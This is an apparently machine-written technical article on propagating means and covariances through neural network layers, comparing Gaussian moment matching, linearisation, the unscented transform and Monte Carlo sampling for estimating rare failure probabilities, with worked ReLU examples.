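# Moment propagation and Gaussian approximations through neural network layers

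## The problem: the output distribution of a network with random inputs

Moment propagation estimates how a neural network's output varies when its input or weights are random. It passes a mean and a variance, or some fuller summary of the distribution, through the network one layer at a time. After each layer, it approximates the true distribution with a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Engineers use it to judge how noise in the data affects a trained network, and researchers use it to train networks that give an uncertainty with each prediction. AI safety researchers have recently become interested in using it to estimate the probability of very rare failures. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random draws and examining the outputs.

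### Networks and Gaussians

A feedforward neural network turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two operations. Each layer first multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, giving y = Wx + b. The entries of y, one for each neuron in the layer, are called pre-activations. The layer then applies a nonlinearity g to each entry separately, z = g(y), and the next layer takes z as its own x. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) write a layer in this form in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. The most important nonlinearity here is the ReLU, max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the step function (or Heaviside function), which is 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 otherwise. The last layer often leaves out the nonlinearity, and its outputs might be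 a price, a steering angle or one score for each class of image.

A Gaussian over a single number has a mean μ, where the bell is centred, and a variance σ², which measures its spread. A Gaussian over a vector of d numbers has a mean vector μ and a d × d covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each number in the vector. The value in row i and column j is the covariance of the i-th and j-th numbers, which is positive when the two tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, which makes it convenient to work with.

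A linear map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, but a nonlinearity generally doesn't, and all the later difficulties with the method come from this. If a pre-activation follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and nonzero variance, the step function outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. A ReLU outputs exactly 0 half of the time and otherwise follows the positive half of the Gaussian. Neither output is Gaussian, because a Gaussian with nonzero variance puts zero probability on any single point.

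### The violation probability

Let X be a random input with a known distribution and f the network. The task is to describe the distribution of f(X), the output distribution. Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021), in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, define it as the push-forward of the input distribution, which gives each set of outputs the probability of the inputs that f maps into it. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, consider a Gaussian X with mean μ and covariance Σ, the usual starting point for moment propagation.

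Safety questions often depend on only one number from that distribution, the violation probability p = P(f(X) in U), where U is the set of outputs considered unsafe or wrong. For a road-sign classifier shown a stop sign, U might contain every output that scores "speed limit" higher than "stop". Wang and Tsiotras (2025) study sets with a single flat boundary, like this one, in *BaB-prob*, a method for checking such safety properties. They fold the comparison of scores into the last linear layer, so that the network has one output and a positive value means "safe". They then check whether P(f(X) > 0) is at least some threshold η, say 0.999, or equivalently whether p is at most 1 − η.

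The randomness can enter through the input. For example, a car's camera adds different noise to every frame, so a fixed network receives a slightly different picture of the same stop sign each time.

Randomness can also enter through the weights. Suppose a network learns to price houses from a few hundred sales in one town, and an owner asks about a lakeside farmhouse unlike any of them. Many settings of the weights fit the sales about equally well but give different prices for the farmhouse. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, instead of a single setting, so its output is random even though the owner described the house exactly. The posterior generally has no formula. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) follows the common practice of replacing it with a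 simpler distribution, such as a Gaussian over the weights.

The meaning of p depends on what is random. If the input is noisy, p is the rate at which one fixed network fails. If the weights are uncertain, p is the posterior probability that the network fails, and it is no more trustworthy than the posterior. In both cases p depends on an assumed distribution, so even an exact calculation under Gaussian camera noise does not give the failure rate in fog.

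### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the true violation probability of some network is 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows it yet.

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) computes the exact distribution of one output of a ReLU network with 12 neurons in three layers. The network classifies iris flowers by species from two measurements, and the output is its score for one species. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each, so one can integrate the input density region by region. However, the number of regions can grow like the layer width raised to the power of input dimension times depth. Kuang and Lin note that the exact problem is NP-hard for networks in general.

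A sound bound is proved to lie on the stated side of the true value, whatever the network. Here, "p is at most 0.004" would be a sound upper bound, even though 0.004 is forty times the true value. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe, which together give a guaranteed range. For procedures that answer yes or no, Wang and Tsiotras call a procedure sound if the property is true whenever the procedure answers yes, and complete if it also answers yes whenever the property is true. Making a bound tight is harder than making it sound, since the bound p ≤ 1 is always sound, as is a procedure that never answers yes.

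A statistical bound comes from random runs and holds with a stated confidence, for example "p is below 0.0003, at 95% confidence". An unlucky draw can make it wrong, but the analyst chooses in advance how often to tolerate that. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a version for networks with uncertain weights. The procedure repeatedly draws a set of weights, formally verifies the resulting fixed network, and counts the successes. It stops once its estimate of the success probability meets the error and confidence the user set beforehand.

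An estimate is a number meant to be close to the true value, with no proof of how close it is or whether it is too high or too low. For example, 0.00002 and 0.0005 could both be estimates of 0.0001, and the accuracy of an estimate can't be judged from the number alone.

An estimator that usually errs on the safe side still does not give a bound. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often a small language model produces a given unlikely word. One method tended to guess too high. It could beat their own, less biased method when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, but it mostly lost when the scoring treated both errors alike. This tendency is useful to know about, but it was observed on test cases where the true answer was available, and it may not hold for another network.

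Some methods give either a proof or an estimate, depending on what they find. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, 2018) searches for rare violations by random simulation. Finding a violation proves that the network can fail, but if the search finds none, the method gives only a statistical estimate that violations are absent or very rare.

### Monte Carlo sampling

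Monte Carlo sampling is the standard way to estimate p. It draws N inputs at random from the distribution of X (or N sets of weights from the posterior), runs the network on each, and estimates p as k/N, where k is the number of runs that land in U. This estimate is right on average. Its typical error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/N), as derived in a lecture handout from Carnegie Mellon University. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many runs. According to course notes from NYU, this rate does not depend on the dimension of the problem. Grid-based integration works better than sampling in one, two or three dimensions but is impractical in hundreds, where sampling is often the only practical option.

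When p is small, the error relative to p matters more than the absolute error. In the running example, 10,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.0001, which is as large as p. Reducing it to a tenth of p takes about 100/p runs, or a million in this example.

The count k is often zero. If the true probability is p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/N at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N. The confidence level describes the procedure. If p were 3/N or more, all N runs would pass at most 5% of the time.

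Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is much older than neural network verification. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting zero complications in more than 30 patients. Drug-safety staff apply the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied it to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, so putting an upper bound on p takes far fewer miles than measuring it accurately.

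The rule requires the runs to be independent. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which builds statistical bounds from sampling, notes that runs are independent if the network carries no information from one to the next. An assistant whose memory persists across conversations would violate that condition.

Sampling treats the network as a black box and requires only independent draws from the input distribution. *SAVER* (2024), a software toolbox for sampling-based verification, includes an example whose inputs follow a Cauchy distribution. The task was to check that the output of a ReLU network stays within a distance of 20,000 of a fixed centre with probability 0.999, and one of the toolbox's two methods needed 12,510 samples. Moment propagation does not apply to this problem because the tails of a Cauchy distribution are so heavy that it has no mean or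 variance.

### Why look for an alternative

One reason to avoid sampling is the computation it takes. For networks of width n and fixed depth, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline of 1/ε² runs, at roughly n² operations each, for an error of about ε. This is manageable for one question about one small network, but the computation becomes substantial when the sampling has to be repeated for every prediction, as in a Bayesian neural network. In timings on a single graphics processor, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that moment propagation took about as long as 300 samples when it kept all covariances, and about as long as one sample when it kept only variances.

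Kuang and Lin also say that sampling scales poorly with the input dimension. This can be true even though the rate in the NYU notes is dimension-free, because that rate holds for one average at a time. A covariance matrix for d outputs has about d²/2 separate entries to estimate, and each run of a larger network takes more compute.

Rare events are harder because plain sampling gives little information about their probability. Parulekar and Liu work with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. If an event has a probability of 1 in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly never produce it. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is correct but 3,000 times the true probability.

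Better sampling methods help up to a point. Importance sampling draws from a distribution tilted towards the failures, then corrects for the tilt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies it to cases where ordinary sampling would need too many draws to see a single example. But Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest targets, the search often finds no triggering input, and the estimate is exactly zero. Multilevel splitting, which Webb uses, breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, such as one in a billion into nine successive chances of one in ten. A method that computes the whole output distribution, including the tails, would avoid the search, but its tails might not be accurate, and a Gaussian approximation is least justified there.

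Sampling noise also affects training, which uses the gradient of a loss to find weight changes that reduce it. If the loss is an average over random weights or inputs, sampling gives a noisy gradient, which Wu, Nowozin and colleagues cite as one reason Bayesian networks had seen little use in practice. Rare failures make this worse, because a batch of samples with no failures gives no direct information about how to prevent them. A formula for the average has no sampling noise and can be differentiated with respect to the weights. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, used their sample-free estimates in this way to train one network to imitate another of a different width.

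Moment propagation estimates p without sampling. It uses the mean and covariance of the input to compute the mean and variance (or covariance) of the first layer's output, then replaces the true output distribution with a Gaussian that has those values, a step called moment matching. It treats that Gaussian as the input to the next layer and repeats the process through the final layer, where the probability that the Gaussian assigns to U is the estimate of p. Macdonald and Wäldchen describe this method under its older name, assumed density filtering, and note that there is no guarantee of how good the approximation is after several layers. Evidence on its accuracy comes from theorems that bound the error under stated conditions, counterexamples in which the method fails badly on small networks, comparisons with very large numbers of Monte Carlo samples, scores on prediction benchmarks, and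 checks against guaranteed bounds.

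## Passing a mean and a variance through one layer at a time

At each layer, moment propagation computes the moments of the output and then treats that output as Gaussian. For the most common layers, the computed moments are exact if the layer's input is Gaussian. When the network's input has Gaussian noise, this condition holds at the first layer but usually not at later ones.

Below, m is the mean vector and S the covariance matrix of the numbers entering a step. For a single neuron, m is a number and s is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

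### The linear map

If x has mean m and covariance S, then y = Wx + b has mean Wm + b. Subtracting this mean from y leaves W(x − m), and averaging the products of each pair of its entries gives the covariance W S Wᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Neither formula depends on the shape of the distribution, so both are exact for any x that has a mean and a covariance.

Diagonal propagation keeps only a list of variances, v, and treats the entries of x as independent, so the variance of the i-th pre-activation is the sum over j of W_ij² v_j. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 on inputs with variances 1 and 3 gets a variance of 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7. The bias shifts the mean but does not change the variance. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) uses this rule for ordinary and convolutional layers in image networks.

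The diagonal rule is exact when the inputs are uncorrelated, as Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018) point out in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*. But neurons in one layer share their inputs, so their outputs are usually correlated. Shekhovtsov and colleagues argue that assuming uncorrelated inputs is at least plausible before training, because high-dimensional random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, which keeps the correlations small, but that argument doesn't cover trained weights.

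If the weights are also random, the linear map adds more variance terms. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) uses this version of the pass as the prediction step when updating a Bayesian network.

### The ReLU and the step function

The average of max(0, y) depends on the whole distribution of y, so a mean and a covariance are no longer enough to compute it. Moment propagation therefore assumes that y is Gaussian. Then y = m + st, where m is the mean of y, s is its standard deviation, and t is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). Let φ(t) be the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

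The ReLU passes y through when t is greater than −m/s and outputs zero otherwise. Its mean output is therefore the integral of (m + st)φ(t) from −m/s to infinity. The m part contributes m times the probability that t exceeds −m/s, which equals Φ(m/s) because the bell curve is symmetric. For the st part, the derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t), so the integral of tφ(t) over the same range is φ(m/s). Adding the two gives

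mean = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s).

The second moment, the average of the squared output, comes from integrating (m + st)² = m² + 2mst + s²t² over the same range. The terms m² and 2mst contribute m²·Φ(m/s) + 2ms·φ(m/s). Integration by parts shows that s²t² contributes s²·Φ(m/s) − ms·φ(m/s). The total is

second moment = (m² + s²)·Φ(m/s) + m·s·φ(m/s),

and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. If m is many standard deviations above zero, Φ(m/s) is close to 1 and φ(m/s) close to 0, so the mean and variance come out almost unchanged, as they should for a neuron that is always on. If m is far below zero, both shrink to zero.

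These formulas predate the current interest in them. Frey and Hinton listed the mean and variance of a unit's output under Gaussian input for linear, step, rectified and sigmoidal units in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (1998; published in *Neural Computation* in 1999). They were training models that represent images in terms of hidden causes, and needed the mean and variance to compute a bound on the probability of the training images. The rectified case still appears in new settings. An appendix to *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) derives it again to train a network without sampling.

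The step function is simpler. Its output is 1 with probability Φ(m/s) and 0 otherwise, so its mean is Φ(m/s) and its variance is Φ(m/s)·(1 − Φ(m/s)). The step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so gradient-based training can't use its slope. Shekhovtsov and colleagues note that its mean under Gaussian input is a smooth function of m, which has a slope that training can use.

Propagating variances also makes the means more accurate. An ordinary forward pass on the average input propagates only means. Shekhovtsov and colleagues give the example of a neuron that should detect a car wheel and a car roof together. Its output is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, of a weighted sum of two inputs that are each either 0 or 1. If each part is present independently with probability 0.5, both are present with probability 0.25, and the neuron's average output is 0.26. Feeding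 in the average inputs, 0.5 and 0.5, gives 0.05. The researchers approximate the average of a sigmoid by Φ(m/√(s² + π²/3)), where m and s² are the mean and variance of the weighted sum and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here m is about −2.9 and s² about 17, and the formula gives 0.26.

### A worked example with two ReLUs

When a standard normal input X (m = 0, s = 1) passes through one ReLU, the output has mean φ(0) = 0.399 and second moment 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. These values are exact because the input is Gaussian.

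Moment matching replaces the output with a Gaussian of mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Its standard deviation is 0.584, so zero lies 0.68 standard deviations below the mean. About 25% of the Gaussian's mass is therefore below zero, although the true output is never negative.

So far, the Gaussian replacement has introduced no error in the mean or the variance. Errors start when these go through another linear map and another ReLU. The table compares three choices for the second pre-activation, where z is the first output. The true values come from integrating over X directly, and the estimates come from putting the matched Gaussian through the ReLU formulas.

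| Second pre-activation | True mean | Estimated mean | True variance | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z + 1 | 1.399 | 1.401 | 0.341 | 0.336 |
| z − 1 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| −z | 0 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.043 |

With z + 1 the estimate is very accurate, because the second ReLU is always on and the matched Gaussian puts less than 1% of its mass below zero. With z − 1 the estimated mean is little more than half the true one, and the estimated variance is about a third of the true one. The Gaussian gives the second ReLU a 15.2% chance of being on, close to the true 15.9%, but its upper tail is too thin. It puts 0.3% of its mass above 1, while the true pre-activation exceeds 1 in 2.3% of cases.

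With −z the network always outputs zero, since z is never negative. The estimate has a positive mean and a standard deviation of about 0.2, because the Gaussian puts a quarter of its probability on negative values of z. So the estimated variance was too low in one case and too high in the other, and only the second layer's weight and bias differed between them.

A single neuron feeding a single neuron is an unfavourable case for the Gaussian approximation. In a real network, a pre-activation sums hundreds of outputs, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms tends towards a Gaussian. *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (Schmitt and Roth, 2021) uses this argument to justify treating the output of a linear layer as Gaussian in sufficiently wide networks. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is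 zero for a Gaussian. One ReLU output z has a skewness of 1.64, while the sum of 100 independent copies has a skewness of 0.16. This improvement depends on the terms being at least nearly independent and on no single term dominating the sum.

Some descriptions of the method, such as Schmitt and Roth's, match moments after the linear map, and others match them after the nonlinearity. The results are the same because a linear map turns a Gaussian into a Gaussian, and the mean and covariance of its output depend only on the mean and covariance of its input.

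### Max-pooling, dropout and attention

Image networks often contain max-pooling layers, which replace a small block of neighbouring values with the largest. The maximum of two Gaussian variables has a known mean and variance, which are 0.564 and 0.682 for two independent standard normals. Larger blocks have no such formula. Gast and Roth approximate the maximum of two values with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then take the maximum of that Gaussian and the next value, continuing first across the block and then down it. An earlier method sorted the values by their means first, which reduces the approximation error, but Gast and Roth found that the order made no significant difference to performance. Schmitt and Roth use a cruder rule that keeps the mean and variance of whichever input has the largest mean. For two standard normals, it returns a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

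If dropout sets a value to zero with probability p and otherwise divides it by 1 − p, the mean stays at m and the variance rises from s² to s² + (s² + m²)·p/(1 − p). *Favour* (Ahle, Karimi and Tang, 2023) gives this rule for whole layers. For example, a neuron with mean 2 and variance 1 that drops out half of the time ends up with variance 6. The rule is exact for any distribution, so dropout adds no approximation of its own.

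Attention, the central operation in today's language models, is harder to handle because it uses the softmax function. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one, so each output depends on every score. Kuang and Lin say that their exact formulas do not extend to softmax, and extending them appears to remain an open problem. Shekhovtsov and colleagues derived several approximations for softmax, which differ in accuracy and in the computation they need. Moment propagation through a language model would therefore have to approximate the moments themselves, in addition to replacing the resulting distribution with a Gaussian.

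### Assumed density filtering

Gast and Roth justify choosing the Gaussian with the same mean and variance over any other Gaussian by deriving the method as assumed density filtering. They describe the network as a chain of random variables, where z₀ is the input and zᵢ, the output of layer i, is a function fᵢ of zᵢ₋₁. The joint distribution of all layers is the distribution of z₀ multiplied by one factor for each layer, and the factor for layer i puts all its probability on zᵢ = fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁). Gast and Roth assume that independent Gaussian noise of equal variance corrupts each input value.

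The method approximates the joint distribution over all neurons with a product of independent Gaussians, one per neuron, chosen one layer at a time. At layer i, it assumes that the Gaussians already chosen for the earlier layers are reasonable. It passes the Gaussian for layer i − 1 through the exact function fᵢ, which gives a distribution P that is usually not Gaussian. It then chooses the Gaussian Q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q.

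The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(p(z)/q(z)) over values z drawn from P, where p and q are the two densities. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. For a Gaussian Q with mean a and variance v, the only part of the divergence that depends on Q is

½·log(2πv) + (Var(P) + (mean(P) − a)²) / (2v).

The squared term vanishes when a equals the mean of P. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero then gives v = Var(P). So the nearest Gaussian in this sense has the same mean and variance as P. If Q can be any Gaussian over the whole layer, including a correlated one, then by the same argument the nearest Q also matches the full covariance matrix. Gast and Roth chose independent Gaussians, so their version is diagonal propagation.

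This argument needs a small qualification for the ReLU. The ReLU's output is exactly zero with positive probability, so the KL divergence from its distribution to any Gaussian is infinite. The expression above is still finite and still ranks the Gaussians, so the conclusion holds, but "nearest" then means the Gaussian that ranks best by that expression.

Even the nearest Gaussian can look very unlike P. If a step function outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the matched Gaussian has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so it peaks at a value the neuron never takes. The divergence averages over draws from P, which heavily penalises a Gaussian that gives low density to values P often produces, so the best Gaussian spreads out to cover both 0 and 1. If P and Q are swapped in the divergence, the best approximation tends to cover one cluster of values and miss the rest.

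The procedure also never revises a Gaussian once it has chosen it. Gast and Roth describe their procedure as a single forward pass of expectation propagation, a more general method that revisits its approximations repeatedly. In one pass, the Gaussian at layer 2 is the nearest one to what layer 2 would produce if the Gaussian at layer 1 were correct, which may not be the nearest to what layer 2 really produces. In the worked example with z − 1, the Gaussian nearest to the true output has mean 0.083 and variance 0.068, while the layerwise procedure gives 0.046 and 0.022. A deeper network repeats the replacement at every layer. Some replacement is unavoidable, since Macdonald and Wäldchen proved that no useful family of distributions passes through ReLU layers unchanged.

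In practice, Gast and Roth add 0.0001 to every variance in every layer for numerical stability, so the variances they carry forward are slightly larger than the moment-matched ones in the derivation.

### Linearisation

Replacing the whole network f with its tangent at the mean input m takes less computation. The output estimate is then a Gaussian with mean f(m) and covariance J S Jᵀ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, evaluated at m. Ordinary backpropagation software can compute this estimate. When a nonlinearity g has no exact formula, Schmitt and Roth use the single-neuron version, with mean g(m) and variance g′(m)²s², where g′ is the slope of g.

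The tangent approximates the network well only near m. Kuang and Lin illustrate this with a one-neuron network, Y = sin(X), where X has mean 0 and variance σ². The sine has slope 1 at zero, so linearisation gives Y the variance σ². The true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2. For σ = 0.1, the linearised variance is 0.0100 and the true variance is 0.0099. For σ = 10, they are 100 and 0.5. The error grows without bound as σ increases, because the variance of a sine cannot exceed 1.

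When a ReLU is linearised, a small change in the mean can greatly change the output variance. The ReLU's slope is 1 above zero and 0 below, so a pre-activation with mean 0.01 and variance 1 keeps its full variance, while one with mean −0.01 loses all of it. The true variance after the ReLU is about 0.34 in both cases. Ahle and colleagues note that, across a whole layer, linearisation deletes every neuron with a negative mean from the covariance matrix and leaves the others unchanged. They say this may have some desirable regularising effect, but also offer an alternative that rescales each neuron to the variance given by the Gaussian formula.

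Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, applied linearisation to networks with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Their test network took in a function, represented by its values at a set of points, and output the result of a nonlinear integro-differential operation on it. They found excellent agreement with Monte Carlo simulation even for large random perturbations of the input, and they attribute this to errors that tend to cancel as they pass through a deep network.

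That explanation depends on the signs of the weights. A leaky ReLU bends upwards, so it never lies below its tangent, and linearisation therefore never overestimates a neuron's output. Because these errors share a sign, they can cancel only when the next layer combines them with weights of both signs. Trained networks usually have such weights, but the positive and negative contributions need not balance, and the two-neuron networks above show what happens when all the contributions have the same sign.

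### The unscented transform

The unscented transform avoids derivatives. As *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) describes it, the method represents the input distribution by a few deterministically chosen "sigma points", passes each one through the function, and computes a weighted mean and covariance from the results. An input with d dimensions has 2d + 1 points, which are the mean and, for each dimension, a pair on opposite sides of it. If the input is Gaussian, the weighted averages are exact for polynomials up to degree three, according to *Unscented and Higher-Order Linear Covariance Fidelity Checks and Measures of Non-Gaussianity* (2025).

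With so few points, a function can vary between them without affecting the estimate. Kuang and Lin take a standard normal X, sigma points at −α, 0 and α, and the network Y = sin(πX/α). The sine is zero at all three points, so the estimated mean and variance of Y are both zero. If α is √3, which also matches the Gaussian's fourth moment, the true variance is 0.499. Multiplying the output by a large weight can make the error arbitrarily large. Kuang and Lin chose this network so that it would be zero at the sigma points, but in a network with many inputs the points cover very little of the space, and the method does not evaluate the network between them.

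The sine examples are deliberately extreme, and moment matching gets both right because the mean and variance of a single sine of a Gaussian can be computed exactly. State estimation, the problem of working out where a moving system is from noisy measurements, offers a more realistic comparison. The classic solution, the Kalman filter, carries a mean and covariance forward in time and corrects them with each measurement. It is optimal when the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. For a nonlinear system, engineers commonly linearise at each time step or use the unscented transform.

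Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tried all three rules on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection with three variables. A network with sine activations modelled the dynamics, and the filter received noisy measurements of only one variable. Measurements were one time unit apart, roughly the time the system takes to complete one circuit of its orbit, whereas earlier work had used steps of 0.01 or less.

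When estimating the state from past and present measurements, moment matching had a root-mean-square error of 9.76, compared with 12.5 for the best unscented filter and 71.1 for linearisation. Linearisation did worse than ignoring the measurements and reporting the same state every time would have done. The version of the unscented transform now standard in filtering places its points much closer to the mean, and its errors were larger again by about a factor of ten. The gap was much narrower when only predicting the next state, with errors of 15.2 for moment matching, 16.2 for the best unscented filter and 21.4 for linearisation.

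The long time step makes this a hard test, and Kuang and Lin say they do not object to the older filters on the problems where people normally use them. They also found that diagonal propagation cannot be used in such a filter, because it sets the covariance between the state and the measurement to zero, so a new measurement never changes the estimate.

### What each rule costs

The table gives the leading cost of each rule for a layer with n inputs and n outputs.

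| Rule | Main work | Cost per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | one matrix–vector product | n² |
| Diagonal propagation | two matrix–vector products | n² |
| Covariance propagation | W S Wᵀ | n³ |
| Linearisation, all output covariances | products of derivative matrices | n³ |
| Unscented transform, d inputs | 2d + 1 forward passes | d·n² |

Diagonal propagation needs three products instead of two when the weights are random, but Schmitt and Roth bring this back to two by tying the variance of each weight to the size of its mean. Linearisation takes much less compute when only one output matters, because one backward pass gives the gradient of that output and the variance then needs a single product with the input covariance. The unscented transform takes little compute for a network with three inputs but a lot for an image classifier with thousands.

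Kuang and Lin timed covariance propagation against 65,536 runs of a refined form of Monte Carlo sampling. On a network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons, covariance propagation took 88 milliseconds and the sampling took 1.79 seconds. With 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, the times were 24 and 878 milliseconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of runs, covariance propagation takes as long as about 3,200 runs of the wide network or 1,800 of the deep one. Plain random sampling with that many runs would estimate an output's mean to within about 2% of the output's standard deviation, without assuming that anything inside the network is Gaussian.

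## Keeping more than a variance: correlations and mixtures

Diagonal propagation keeps only one variance per neuron, which can cause large errors, as a simple network from Kuang and Lin shows. The network copies a standard normal input X into m hidden neurons, applies no nonlinearity, and outputs their average. This average is X, so the true output variance is 1. Diagonal propagation treats the copies as independent and computes a variance of 1/m. With 25 neurons, that is a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1. If outputs above 1 count as violations, the true violation probability is 15.9%, but the estimate is about 3 in 10 million.

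### Neurons that share inputs

Shared inputs make neurons in the same layer correlated. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the covariance of two neurons' pre-activations is the dot product of their weight vectors. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0) have pre-activations with covariance 1 and correlation 0.71.

When a neuron in the next layer adds up outputs z₁, …, zₙ with weights a₁, …, aₙ, the variance of the result is

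sum over i of aᵢ²·Var(zᵢ) + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢaⱼ·Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Diagonal propagation keeps only the first sum, which has n terms, and drops the second, which has n(n − 1). In a wide layer, many small covariances can therefore add up to more than all the variances.

The missing terms can have either sign. If a neuron adds up several neurons that respond to the same feature, the terms are mostly positive and diagonal propagation is overconfident. If it subtracts one copy of X from another, the true variance is 0 and diagonal propagation gives 2. With random weights of both signs, the terms tend to cancel. But trained networks often add up neurons that agree, so overconfidence is the more common error. Kuang and Lin found it in many of their 108 test cases, including a wide network with trained weights and sine activations.

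### The covariance of two ReLU outputs

Covariance propagation needs the covariance of every pair of outputs after the nonlinearity. The simplest case is two ReLUs whose pre-activations are standard normal with correlation r. Their outputs have covariance

[√(1 − r²) + r·(π − arccos r)] / (2π) − 1/(2π).

The first fraction is the average product of the two outputs, and 1/(2π) is the product of their means, 0.399 × 0.399. People call this the arc-cosine formula because of the arccos term, which comes from the probability that both neurons are on, (π − arccos r)/(2π).

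At r = 0.5, both neurons are on a third of the time. The average product is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.866/(2π) = 0.304, and subtracting 0.159 leaves a covariance of 0.145. Each output has variance 0.341, so the ReLU weakens the correlation from 0.5 to 0.43. At r = −1, one neuron is always off when the other is on, so the product is always zero and the covariance is −0.159.

Ignoring a correlation of 0.5 causes a large error in a wide layer. Suppose 100 ReLU neurons have standard normal pre-activations and every pair has correlation 0.5. The average of their outputs has variance 0.147, but diagonal propagation gives 0.0034, which underestimates the standard deviation by a factor of more than six. Adding neurons makes the error worse, because the true variance levels off near 0.145 while the diagonal estimate falls towards zero.

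### Pre-activations with any mean

The arc-cosine formula requires pre-activations with mean zero. Biases shift the means, and ReLU outputs are never negative, so the next layer's pre-activations rarely have mean zero either. Deterministic variational inference, the method of Wu, Nowozin and colleagues for networks with random weights, approximates the covariance from its behaviour at zero and at very large means. Wright and colleagues derived a general series. Let the two pre-activations have means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation r, and let M₁ and M₂ be the mean outputs of the two neurons. Then

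Cov(z₁, z₂) = sum over k ≥ 1 of (rᵏ/k!) · (s₁ᵏ·∂ᵏM₁/∂m₁ᵏ) · (s₂ᵏ·∂ᵏM₂/∂m₂ᵏ).

Each coefficient describes how a neuron's mean output changes with its mean input. The first derivative is the neuron's average slope, which for a ReLU is Φ(m/s), the probability that the neuron is on. The k = 1 term therefore treats each neuron as a straight line with that slope. Later terms correct for curvature, starting with the second derivative, which for a ReLU is φ(m/s)/s.

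For the two standard normal pre-activations with r = 0.5, the first term gives 0.125. The second raises the total to 0.1449, the third is zero, and the fourth brings it to 0.1453, which agrees with the arc-cosine value. The series converges more slowly when neurons are strongly correlated. At r = 1, four terms give 0.336, compared with the exact value of 0.341.

The series works for any nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately, provided the mean output and its derivatives exist. Each nonlinearity needs its own derivatives, which Wright and colleagues give to any order for the step function, the ReLU and the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU equal to x·Φ(x). For n neurons, k terms of the series take about k·n² operations, usually far fewer than the n³ for the linear map W S Wᵀ.

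Kuang and Lin replaced the series with closed forms for five nonlinearities: the ReLU, the GELU, the step function, the sine and the probit, an S-shaped curve equal to 2Φ(x) − 1. For two ReLUs, write a = m₁/s₁ and b = m₂/s₂. Let Φ₂(a, b; r) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation r fall below a and b respectively, and let φ₂ be their joint density. The average product of the outputs is

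(m₁m₂ + r·s₁s₂)·Φ₂(a, b; r)
+ m₂s₁·φ(a)·Φ((b − ra)/√(1 − r²))
+ m₁s₂·φ(b)·Φ((a − rb)/√(1 − r²))
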